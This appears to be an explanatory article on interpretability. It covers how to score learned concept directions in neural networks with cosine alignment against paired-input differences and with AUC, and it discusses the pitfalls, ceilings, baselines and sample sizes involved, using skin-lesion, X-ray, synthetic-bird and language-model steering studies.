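# Measuring how well a learned concept direction matches the true one: cosine alignment and separability

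## What is a concept direction, and what are the two scores?

A concept direction is a vector that represents a human-understandable concept, such as "stripes" or "this statement is true", as a particular combination of the numbers a neural network computes internally. Researchers can inspect these numbers to understand how the network produces its outputs, but they come in lists of hundreds or thousands, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. Researchers usually learn a concept direction from labelled examples and can check it with two scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely the learned direction aligns with a known one. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the direction separates inputs that have the concept from inputs that lack it.

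The ISIC2019 dataset contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, including melanoma, a skin cancer. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) printed a timestamp onto 1% of the melanoma photographs and trained image-recognition networks on the altered dataset. The timestamp has no medical meaning, but it appears only on melanomas, so a network can improve its training score a little by using it to predict melanoma. To find out whether a network does this, or to stop it, researchers first need a way to identify how the network represents the timestamp.

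### Activations and the assumption of linearity

A network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The activation a(x) is the vector of numbers at one chosen layer for the input x. If the layer has m neurons, a(x) has m entries. The rest of the network (its "head") turns those entries into a diagnosis. The layers of an image network often produce a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels, which researchers can flatten into a vector. For a language model, they commonly use the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that vector has 2,304 entries. The choice of layer matters because early layers of image networks tend to pick up colours and edges, while later ones tend to pick up more abstract things such as a band-aid.

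The assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of their features this way. The strong version has known counterexamples. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some represent numbers in a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

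How a concept is defined can determine whether a linear classifier recovers it accurately. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone" instead. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. A claim about the timestamp would apply to one layer of one network on stamped and unstamped lesion photographs.

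### Two ways to learn the direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the vision literature's name for a learned concept direction, concept activation vector (CAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their method does not require retraining the network. They collect inputs that show the concept (about 30 images from a search engine in some of their experiments) and random inputs as counterexamples. They run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

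Such a classifier computes a score s = w·a(x) + b, where w·a(x) is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and b is a constant. It predicts "timestamp" when s is positive. The points where s = 0 form a flat boundary through activation space, and the probe weight vector w stands at right angles to it. That w is the CAV. Several standard methods will fit it. With the label t equal to +1 for a stamped photograph and −1 for an unstamped one, and with λ setting the strength of a penalty on large weights, they differ in what they minimise:

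| Method | Quantity minimised over the training examples |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | average of (t − s)², plus λ times a penalty on the length of w |
| Lasso | average of (t − s)², plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero |
| Logistic regression | average of log(1 + e^(−ts)), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability |
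| Support vector machine (SVM) | average of max(0, 1 − ts), plus λ times a penalty on the length of w |

All four criteria reward getting the label right. None of them contains a term for how the activation moves when somebody stamps a photograph.

The other way to learn a direction involves no classifier at all. Average the activations of the stamped photographs, average those of the unstamped ones, and subtract:

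$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This is the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it in *The Geometry of Truth* to look for a "truth" direction in language models. Pahde and colleagues get the same vector from a regression that predicts the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. With labels of 0 and 1, the least-squares answer is μ⁺ − μ⁻.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons that both respond to how bright a photograph is, and the first also responds to the timestamp. A dark, a medium and a bright photograph without the stamp give the activations (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 6). Stamping them adds 2 to the first neuron, giving (2, 0), (5, 3) and (8, 6). The mean is (5, 3) for the stamped photographs and (3, 3) for the unstamped ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is the change the stamp made. A support vector machine with no tolerance for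 errors, fitted to the same six points, returns the weights (1, −1). With b = −1, its score is +1 for every stamped photograph and −1 for every unstamped one, so it separates the classes perfectly, but its weight vector points 45 degrees away from the change the stamp made.

Neither procedure has a built-in way to detect when it has gone wrong. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV. To guard against this, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and keep only the concepts whose effect on the network's predictions is consistent across runs. This filters out meaningless directions, but it does not catch a direction that is tilted away from the true one in the same way every time, as the support vector machine's is in the example above.

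### Detecting a concept and changing it

Whether a 45-degree tilt matters depends on what the direction is for. One use is to detect whether a new photograph has a timestamp, using the dot product of its activation with the direction. The other is to describe how the activation changes when a timestamp is added and everything else stays the same.

Three common techniques need the learned direction to align closely with the true one. Sensitivity tests, for which Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs, measure how the network's output responds to a small step along the direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to a language model's activations as it generates text, for example to make the text more truthful. Concept removal retrains the network until its output stops responding to movement along the direction. If an engineer tries to remove a timestamp concept using a tilted vector,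 the retraining removes some mixture of the timestamp and other things.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that detecting a concept and manipulating it call for different kinds of mathematical object. This challenges the standard picture, described in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), in which the same direction supports both jobs and the size of an activation's projection onto it gives the strength of the concept. A probe weight vector is a readout, a rule for turning an activation into a number, while a difference of means is a displacement from one place in activation space to another. Software stores both as lists of m numbers, but they respond differently to a change of units. If every value of one neuron doubles, the matching entry of a displacement also doubles, while the matching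 weight of a readout has to halve for the score to stay the same.

Experiments on language models suggest that this distinction matters in practice. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, for true and false statements about cities, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Logistic regression and the difference of means classified these with very similar accuracy. They then added each direction to the activations of false statements to see whether the model would start to label them true. Adding the logistic regression direction closed 13% of the gap between the model's outputs on false and true statements, compared with 77% for the difference of means. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the figures were 55% and 58%, so the advantage varies a great deal even within one family of models.

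Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a more careful comparison on three newer models. They built a range of directions from a classifier-like one to the difference of means, and compared them at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was, in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept they examined.

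One result seems to count against the difference of means. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference of means between the two sets of activations separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A second detection direction, taken from the model's output weights, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that produces refusals. For a simpler behaviour, whether the model wraps its JSON output in a code fence, a single vector worked for both detection and control.

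"This entity is invented" and "refuse to answer" are different concepts, and a model may represent the first without refusing to answer. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, between a representation that forms in the activations and one that later computation uses. So "change" can mean how the activation shifts when we add the concept to the input, or how the output shifts when we move the activation. In the rest of this text, cosine alignment concerns the first. Its ground truth is the shift in activation when we add the stamp to the photograph, whether or not the diagnosis changes.

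### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling a vector doesn't change it. In the two-neuron example, the stamp's true effect is (2, 0) and the support vector machine's weights are (1, −1). Their dot product is 2·1 + 0·(−1) = 2 and their lengths are 2 and √2, so the cosine is 2 / (2√2) ≈ 0.71.

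Computing cosine alignment for a real network requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues get it from pairs of photographs that differ only in the stamp and average the cosine over the pairs.

### AUC

AUC requires no true direction, only labels. Take the dot product of every activation with the direction under test, which gives each input one score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it. With n⁺ inputs of the first kind and n⁻ of the second, it comes down to counting pairs:

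$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which } s^+ > s^-}{n^+ \, n^-}$$

where a tie counts as half a pair. A value of 1 means that every input with the concept outscores every input without it, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

Along the difference of means (2, 0), the three stamped photographs of the example score 4, 10 and 16, and the unstamped ones 0, 6 and 12. The 4 is higher than only the 0, the 10 is higher than the 0 and the 6, and the 16 is higher than all three. The stamped photograph therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, and the AUC is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. Raising the 16 to 1,600 would not change the AUC, because only the order of the scores matters. The constant b in a classifier's score has no effect either, since it shifts all scores equally. Researchers normally compute the AUC on examples that they held back when learning the direction. Six points are too few for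 that, so this example only illustrates the counting.

### Opposite rankings

The two scores can rank the same pair of directions in opposite order, and in the example they do:

| Direction | Cosine with the true change | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Support vector machine, (1, −1) | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The support vector machine separates better because subtracting the second neuron cancels the brightness, but the same subtraction turns its weights away from the direction of the stamp's effect. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a study of how to steer language models towards truthful answers, had already noted that when activations spread unevenly in different directions, the best separating boundary need not be perpendicular to the difference of means. The opposite rankings also occur outside this invented example. In the image networks of Pahde and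 colleagues, support vector machines gave the better AUC and differences of means gave the better cosine, so a researcher who looked only at AUC would have picked a different direction from one who looked only at cosine.

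## How do paired inputs give a ground-truth direction?

Cosine alignment requires a true direction, but nobody writes the timestamp direction into a network. It forms during training, and nothing in the weights labels it. Pahde and colleagues get around this by editing the photograph instead of searching the network:

1. Take a photograph without a timestamp, x⁻.
2. Make a copy and print the timestamp on it, leaving everything else alone. Call the copy x⁺.
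3. Run both through the same trained network and record the activation at the same layer.
4. Subtract the activation of x⁻ from that of x⁺.

The result is the paired difference:

$$\delta = a(x^+) - a(x^-)$$

The two versions share the mole, the skin tone and the lighting, and whatever these add equally to both activations cancels in the subtraction. In the two-neuron example, the bright photograph gives (8, 6) with the stamp and (6, 6) without it, so the brightness cancels and δ = (2, 0). Computing δ requires only one photograph, with and without the stamp, and no classifier.

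Another photograph may give a somewhat different δ, however. Pahde and colleagues therefore compute the cosine between the learned direction h and the paired difference of each of the n photographs, and average the results:

$$\text{cosine alignment} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h, \delta_i)$$

They chose this definition because it matches the idea behind sensitivity tests, which is that moving an activation along the concept direction should correspond to adding the concept to the input.

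Researchers still need to learn directions from labelled examples because they can't edit most of the concepts they care about. They can add a timestamp to a photograph, but they can't make a benign mole in a picture malignant while keeping the rest of the picture fixed. They therefore use paired inputs to test which learning method recovers the timestamp direction, then assume that the method also works for concepts for which they have no pairs. The concepts that are easy to edit tend to be visually simple, so a method that works on them could still fail on "malignant".

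### Three datasets with an editable concept

Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they could make pairs at will. In each, they tied the concept to a class the network had to predict, which encouraged the network to represent it.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Concept | Where it occurs in training | How the two inputs of a pair differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin photographs | one of eight diagnoses | timestamp | 1% of melanomas | timestamp printed or not |
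| Pediatric Bone Age, 12,611 hand X-rays | one of five age groups | raised brightness | 20% of one age group | pixel values raised or not |
| FunnyBirds, 6,000 synthetic birds | one of ten classes | one body part, such as a particular beak | every bird of one class | that part kept or swapped for another |

The timestamp occupies a small area of the photograph, but the brightness edit changes the whole X-ray, so a method that works by finding the right patch of the image has no advantage there. All the brightened X-rays come from children aged 92 to 137 months (about seven and a half to eleven and a half years).

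FunnyBirds generates pictures of artificial birds from four beaks, three eyes, four feet, nine tails and six wings. Pahde and colleagues used it to create ten classes, each with exactly one defining part. A yellow beak of the first shape makes a bird class 1, for example, and a red wing of the first shape makes it class 5. All other parts are random. A network can classify these birds only by using the defining part, whereas it can diagnose most patients while ignoring a timestamp or a brightness change.

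Tying the concept to a class also matters because a paired difference alone isn't evidence that the network represents the edited thing as a unit. The difference δ records how the activation responds to an edit. Changing pixels changes activations, so even a network never trained on images with timestamps would produce some nonzero δ.

ISIC2019 also contains real band-aids, rulers and skin markings. A photograph with a real band-aid has no matching copy without it, so Pahde and colleagues cut the band-aid out along a computed mask and paste it onto a clean photograph. The pasted version becomes x⁺ and the clean one x⁻. They use these pairs to measure how strongly a network still responds to band-aids after retraining, and compare cosines on the three controlled datasets.

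### What can spoil a pair

The subtraction isolates the concept only if the edit changes nothing else. A timestamp also hides whatever is under it, so if it covers the edge of a mole, δ includes the loss of that edge. Brightening an X-ray can reduce contrast in the brightest parts of the bones, because pixels already near the maximum can't get much brighter. If the mask used to cut out a band-aid is too large, the edit also pastes in a rim of another patient's skin. Side effects that vary at random from pair to pair tend to average out, but the rim of skin appears in every pair, so averaging leaves it in the "true" direction.

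The edited picture may also look unlike anything in the training data. A pasted band-aid has hard edges and the lighting of a different photograph, so part of the network's response may be to these oddities. One control would be to paste in a patch of ordinary skin with the same outline. If that produced a paired difference similar to the band-aid's, much of the supposed band-aid direction would come from the pasting itself.

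The timestamp and brightness edits are safer in this respect because the network trained on pictures with exactly these edits. But the training set contained stamps only on melanomas, so a stamped benign mole is still a new combination, and the network may respond to it differently than to a stamped melanoma.

FunnyBirds avoids unnatural pictures by replacing the part instead of deleting it, since a bird with no beak would look stranger than a bird with a different one. But replacement changes what the subtraction measures. Suppose beak 1 contributes a vector e₁ to the activation and beak 3 contributes e₃. Swapping one for the other gives

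$$\delta = e_1 - e_3$$

which is the arrival of beak 1 combined with the departure of beak 3. For the next bird the random replacement may be beak 4, and then δ = e₁ − e₄. If the three contributions have equal length and lie at right angles to each other, the cosine between these two paired differences is only 0.5. Both are supposed to be the true direction for the same beak, and they disagree by 60 degrees even though the network treats every beak in a perfectly regular way.

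The choice of replacement affects δ in two more ways. In Pahde and colleagues' example, a yellow beak of the third shape replaces a yellow beak of the first shape. Their concept includes the colour, but both beaks are yellow, so whatever represents yellow can cancel out of δ. The replacement beak is also the defining part of class 3, so δ contains the removal of evidence for that class along with the addition of the concept.

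Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining Explainability* that a learned concept direction can also depend on where the concept sits in the picture. If the training examples have stripes only on the left, the direction may represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. This is expected in convolutional image networks, because each number in the layer's grid depends on one region of the picture. A band-aid pasted in the top left corner and one pasted in the bottom right mostly change different entries of a(x). If a researcher flattens the grid into a single vector, the two paired differences may have little in common.

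The rest of the picture can change the stamp's effect even when its position stays fixed. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose the stamp adds 2 to some neuron just before this step. In a photograph where the neuron was at 1, it rises to 3, and the paired difference is 2. In a photograph where it was at −3, it rises only to −1, so it becomes 0 with or without the stamp, and the paired difference is 0. A stamp can therefore have the same effect on every photograph in one layer and different effects in the next. Nicolson and colleagues reject a closely related assumption, that a concept vector in one layer has an equivalent vector in a later layer that works for every input.

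Paired differences can therefore disagree for two reasons. The edit may be sloppy, in which case a better edit would help, or the edit may be fine but the layer may have no single direction for the concept. In the second case, the average of the δ's can still be computed easily, but it may not describe any individual photograph well. Reporting how much the paired differences vary, along with their average, would at least reveal that there is a problem.

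### Planting the direction instead

All of these problems come from having to obtain the activations from an input. A researcher can instead choose a direction and generate activations from it directly, without a picture or a network.

Pahde and colleagues do this in two dimensions. Each artificial activation starts as random noise. They add (1, 0) only to activations with the concept, so the true direction is (1, 0) by definition. They then add a distractor, which is more noise along a line at an angle τ, and record how each learned direction changes as they vary τ. A larger version has 1,024 dimensions, with the concept in one of them, the rotated noise, and another 100 distractors in random positions.

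They also choose how the output depends on the concept, so the correct sensitivity is known. In one experiment, they place the concept along (1, 1) and use a linear classifier with weights (1, −1). The dot product of the two is zero, so the classifier is insensitive to the concept, and any method that reports sensitivity is wrong. Researchers rarely have a known answer like this for a real network.

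A more recent test plants two directions per concept in synthetic data. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2026) distinguish an encoding direction, along which the network writes the concept into the activation, from a decoding direction, which later computation uses to read it out. Their method recovers the planted pairs in these toy settings without using labels. They built the test to check this one method, so it isn't a shared benchmark.

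A paired difference estimates only the encoding direction, the direction in which the representation shifts when the concept changes. A probe such as a support vector machine learns a readout direction, which it uses to detect the concept, so scoring it against the paired difference compares two different kinds of direction. Planting both an encoding and a readout direction would give each learned vector its own target.

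When activations are generated with a planted direction, the true direction is known exactly, but whoever generates them also chooses the distractors. In the experiments of Pahde and colleagues, the distractor noise averages zero and is unrelated to the label. They prove that such noise leaves the difference of means unchanged on average, so with enough data it must approach the planted direction. The toy experiments are therefore a good demonstration of how classifiers go wrong but a weak test of the difference of means, because they leave out distractors that correlate with the label, which would push it away from the true direction.

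In that situation, the concepts are correlated. For example, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak have a particular tail. Suppose 10% of the other birds have that tail. The difference of means between birds with and without the beak then contains the beak's full effect plus 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the tail's effect. If the two effects are equal in length and at right angles, the cosine with the true beak direction is 1/√(1 + 0.6²) ≈ 0.86. Collecting more birds won't improve it.

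Other synthetic datasets provide a different kind of ground truth. Nicolson and colleagues built one called Elements, whose images contain several simple objects. Each object has seven properties: colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift, and position. The researcher chooses which properties define each class and which combinations can occur, and so knows which concepts the class labels depend on. Nicolson and colleagues preferred this to pasting objects into real scenes, as an earlier benchmark had done, because it is hard to establish in real photographs how concepts relate to the classes or how similar the concepts are.

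Knowing that stripes define class 2 doesn't tell us the direction of "stripes" in layer 10, so Elements alone provides no true direction to compare with a learned one by cosine. But a program draws the images, so a researcher could redraw one with only a single object's texture changed. This would give a cleaner pair than any made by cutting and pasting, though the objects would be much simpler than a skin lesion.

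Some benchmarks provide only concept labels, which are enough to compute an AUC but not a cosine. *AXBENCH* (2025), which compares ways of controlling language models, uses synthetic text with concept labels as its ground truth for detection.

### When the comparison is circular

Paired inputs create one more problem, and it concerns how researchers use the pairs. Suppose a researcher makes n pairs and computes the difference of means from those same 2n pictures. Then every photograph appears once with the stamp and once without it, and

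$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i^-) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i$$

With paired inputs, the difference of means equals the average paired difference for any network, layer or edit, even a bad edit. Its cosine with the average paired difference is therefore always 1, and a classifier's direction can at best match that.

The two-neuron example has this flaw. Its six points are three photographs, each with and without the stamp, so the difference of means was certain to have a cosine of 1.00. That result is therefore no evidence that the method is good at finding the true change.

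Pahde and colleagues average the cosines. The direction with the highest average cosine is found by rescaling every δ to length 1 and then averaging them. This direction is the same as the difference of means if all the δ's are equally long. If their lengths vary, it can score slightly higher than the difference of means, which still starts with a large advantage.

To see what happens without pairs, let each photograph appear only once, either stamped or unstamped. The difference of means now splits into two parts:

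$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \bar{\delta} + (m_s - m_u)$$

Here δ̄ is the average effect of the stamp on the stamped photographs, m_s is the average activation those photographs would have had without it, and m_u is the average activation of the unstamped photographs. The bracketed term is the difference between the two groups before stamping. It is exactly zero with complete pairs. If the researcher picks photographs for stamping at random, it shrinks as the number of photographs grows, but adding photographs does not remove a systematic difference between the groups.

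Four photographs of increasing brightness have activations (0, 0), (3, 3), (6, 6) and (9, 9). We stamp two of them, which adds (2, 0) to the activation of each, as before.

| Photographs that get the stamp | Difference of means | Its cosine with (2, 0) | Support vector machine | Its cosine with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest and brightest | (2, 0) | 1.00 | (1, −1) | 0.71 |
| The two brightest | (8, 6) | 0.80 | (5, 3) | 0.86 |

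In the first row, both groups have the same average brightness, so the bracket is zero and the difference of means matches the true direction exactly. In the second row, the stamped photographs were already brighter before they were stamped. The bracket is (6, 6), which moves the difference of means so far from the true direction that the support vector machine's direction is closer. The example shows that the ranking of the two methods can depend on which photographs contain the concept, though four points prove nothing about real networks.

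This is a real possibility in the ISIC2019 design, where only melanomas carry stamps. Comparing the stamped photographs with all the unstamped ones would leave the difference between melanomas and the whole collection in the bracket. Comparing stamped melanomas with unstamped melanomas would remove most of that difference. On a melanoma task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of examples without the concept can substantially change what a learned direction means.

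Holding out some pairs for scoring isn't enough. If the learning data also consist of complete pairs, the bracket is still zero there, and the difference of means equals the average δ of one set of photographs, which will normally be close to the average δ of another. A fair test must keep the scoring photographs out of the learning data and include each photograph in the learning data only once. The learning data should also keep the correlations that researchers would meet in practice, such as stamps that occur only on melanomas, because a method learned from ordinary labelled examples has to cope with them.

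Pahde and colleagues' definition of the alignment score doesn't show whether their comparison meets these conditions. The score averages over "all samples", and the paper uses the same symbol for this set as for the data used to learn the difference of means. The higher cosine of the difference of means would follow largely from the arithmetic if both were the same complete set of pairs, but it would be a real finding if they learned the directions from the training data in the table above, where stamped photographs have no unstamped twins.

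Two of their additional experiments test whether the identity explains the result, but only the first helps answer the question. In the first, they reduced the number of stamped photographs available for learning, and the difference of means stayed closer to the truth than the classifiers did. If they removed stamped photographs and kept the unstamped ones, most of the unstamped photographs no longer had a twin, so the identity can't explain the result. In the second, they labelled some unstamped photographs as stamped, and again the difference of means held up. However, if a random fraction p of the "stamped" examples are in fact unstamped, their average becomes (1 − p)μ⁺ + pμ⁻, and the difference of means becomes (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is shorter but points the same way. The method would therefore pass the second test even with complete pairs, so passing it doesn't rule out the identity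 as the explanation.

The band-aids provide less direct evidence. Photographs with real band-aids have no matching copies without them, so a direction learned from these photographs can't match the pasted pairs by arithmetic alone. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore the learned direction, then used the pasted pairs to measure how sensitive the networks still were to band-aids. In three of the four networks in their main comparison, the difference of means left the least sensitivity. In the fourth, a vision transformer, it left more sensitivity than any of the classifiers did, and more than before retraining.

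## What does a cosine alignment of 0.6 mean?

A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. Moving an activation one unit along a learned timestamp direction with this cosine shifts it 0.6 units along the true direction and 0.8 units perpendicular to it. An alignment score for a real network is harder to interpret than the cosine between two fixed vectors, because it averages over photographs whose activations may shift differently when a timestamp is added, and because the learned direction comes from a limited number of examples.

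### The ceiling

Let ā be the averaged score of a learned direction h over n paired differences δᵢ. The cosine ignores length, so we can replace each δᵢ by uᵢ, the same vector rescaled to length 1. Averaging the cosines then amounts to averaging the uᵢ first and taking one dot product at the end:

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h,\delta_i) = \frac{h\cdot\bar u}{\lVert h\rVert} = R\,\cos(h,\bar u), \qquad \bar u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad R=\lVert\bar u\rVert$$

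A cosine is at most 1, so no direction can score above R, and R equals 1 only if every paired difference points the same way.

If three photographs have unit differences that point at −40°, 0° and +40°, the sideways parts of the outer two cancel, and the average of the three has length R = (1 + 2 cos 40°)/3 ≈ 0.844. The best possible direction is 0°, and its average cosine with the three differences is also 0.844.

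A researcher could instead compute a single cosine between h and the mean paired difference δ̄. When all the differences are equally long, as in this example, the single cosine equals ā/R, and the same direction would score 1.00. When the lengths vary, long differences dominate δ̄, whereas the averaged score counts every photograph equally, including those where the stamp has little effect. The single cosine measures how well h matches the stamp's average effect, while the averaged score measures how well h matches its effect on individual photographs. Either is reasonable, but an averaged score is hard to interpret without R.

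The ceiling can be well below 1 even when the network behaves very regularly. In the FunnyBirds example, swapping beak 1 for another beak gave differences of the form e₁ − e₃ or e₁ − e₄. If the other three beaks are equally common replacements, and all four contributions have the same length and are at right angles to each other, R is about 0.82. The vector e₁, which is exactly what beak 1 contributes to the activation, scores only 0.71.

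R is easy to compute from the pairs, but a small number of pairs inflates it. Ten unrelated paired differences would give R ≈ 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The average cosine between distinct paired differences, c̄, does not have this problem, and for large n the ceiling is close to √c̄.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured something very close to this ceiling for 36 datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each dataset tests one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. The two inputs in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer that matches the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. Braun computed the cosine between each of 250 paired differences and their mean. These cosines were high for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but for the hardest, the differences varied widely in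 direction, and some were at right angles to the mean. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) also reports that steering is more successful when the paired differences agree more in direction.

So the ceiling varies a lot between concepts, even within one layer of one model. Part of this variation may come from the question format. Suppose the matching answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half. The difference between the two letters then has opposite signs in the two halves, so it cancels in the mean but remains in each paired difference. If the letter component is as long as the behaviour component and at right angles to it, R drops to 0.71 even if the model represents the behaviour the same way in every pair.

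### The floor

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. If a direction is chosen uniformly at random in m dimensions, its squared cosines with the m axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/m. The same is true of its squared cosine with any fixed vector. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, which is 0.044 for m = 512 and 0.011 for m = 8,192. For an averaged score, the standard deviation is smaller by the factor R.

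A cosine of 0.6 in 512 dimensions is more than 13 standard deviations above chance, but beating chance is a very weak test of alignment, because nearly perpendicular directions can pass it in high dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between a direction for detecting invented entities and the refusal direction is 0.12. That is nearly six standard deviations above zero, yet the two directions are 83 degrees apart.

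Uniformly random directions are also the wrong baseline if a few dimensions dominate the activations. Suppose one neuron varies so strongly that it accounts for half the squared length of the true difference and of every direction learned from the data. That neuron alone then contributes +0.5 or −0.5 to the cosine, regardless of the concept or how many other neurons the layer has. Uniformly random directions don't show this effect because they give the neuron no special weight.

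Shuffling the labels shows how much alignment can come from the dominant dimensions alone. The researcher keeps the activations, randomly reassigns the labels "stamped" and "unstamped", learns a direction by the usual method, scores it against the true paired differences, and repeats this many times. The shuffled directions contain no information about the stamp, but they lean towards the dominant dimensions as much as any direction learned from those activations would. Nicolson and colleagues used a similar pair of baselines to compare concept vectors between layers: vectors learned from random images and vectors with random entries.

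Directions for other concepts are a stricter baseline. If a band-aid direction scores 0.5 against the timestamp's paired differences, a timestamp direction that scores 0.6 captures little that is specific to timestamps. How strict the baseline is depends on the other concept. In networks trained on the synthetic Elements images, Nicolson and colleagues often found negative cosines between directions for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, so these would make too easy a baseline. In a version of the dataset where red and triangles occurred only together, the red and triangle directions had a cosine close to the one between separately learned directions for the same concept. No direction could beat that baseline by much, because training on those images doesn't require the network to distinguish the two concepts.

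*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares a speech model's emotion directions learned from one half of a group of ten speakers with those learned from the other half. The "happy" direction from one half had a cosine of 0.60 with the other half's "happy" direction and 0.59 with its "surprise" direction. For "angry", the figures were 0.65 and 0.60. For "sad", the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. The emotions with only a small gap between these two cosines were also the ones that missed their target when the researchers used the directions to steer the model's speech.

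Without the split into halves, every direction was computed from all ten speakers, and the directions for different emotions looked more alike. Roughly a third of that apparent similarity came from the shared voices. A baseline direction should therefore be computed from different examples than the direction it is compared with.

### How many examples the direction needs

A method that is right on average can still score 0.6 if it had too little data. Suppose we compute a difference of means from n⁺ stamped and n⁻ unstamped photographs, all of them different, and the two groups were alike before the stamping. The result is the true mean difference δ̄ plus a sampling error. The expected squared length of that error is tr(Σ)(1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻), where Σ is the within-class covariance (how activations vary among photographs with the same label) and tr(Σ), its trace, is the sum of the variances of all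 the neurons. In many dimensions, the error lies almost at right angles to δ̄, so Pythagoras gives the expected cosine:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n^+}+\frac{1}{n^-}\right)}}$$

Suppose the stamp moves activations by 1 unit and tr(Σ) = 100, so a typical photograph is about 10 units from its class mean. The expected cosine is then 0.22 with 10 photographs per class, 0.58 with 100, 0.6 with about 113, and 0.91 with 1,000. The approximation is less accurate when a few dimensions dominate Σ, because the error is then concentrated in those dimensions and the cosine varies more from sample to sample.

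The size of the smaller group limits the expected cosine. With 50 stamped photographs and unlimited unstamped ones, the expected cosine is 0.58, the same as with 100 of each. Examples with the concept are usually scarcer than examples without it. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, averages 50 examples per concept, according to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

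Far fewer examples are needed with complete pairs, because only the variation among the δᵢ adds to the error. Braun tested this by drawing random subsets from 500 pairs and comparing each subset's mean difference with the mean difference of all 500. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high because the 500 pairs include the subset. For a dataset that just reaches 0.90 with 100 pairs, correcting for the overlap gives a cosine of about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited pairs would produce.

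The same arithmetic gives the highest averaged score that any direction could get on such a dataset. If the paired differences are about equally long, this maximum, R, is only about 0.18. A hundred pairs are enough to estimate the mean direction quite well, but even the mean direction could not score above 0.18, so an averaged score of 0.15 would be a good result on this dataset.

Braun also tried prompts that put an instruction or worked examples before the question, and recorded the activation before any answer. For most datasets, ten such pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.7 or higher, but the resulting vectors didn't steer the model any better. Each pair contrasts an instruction to show the behaviour with an instruction to avoid it, and much of what the paired differences have in common may be the effect of these instructions. Across all the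 prompt types, vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. A high ceiling means that the paired differences point in similar directions, but the direction they share may not be that of the concept.

### Consistency over refits

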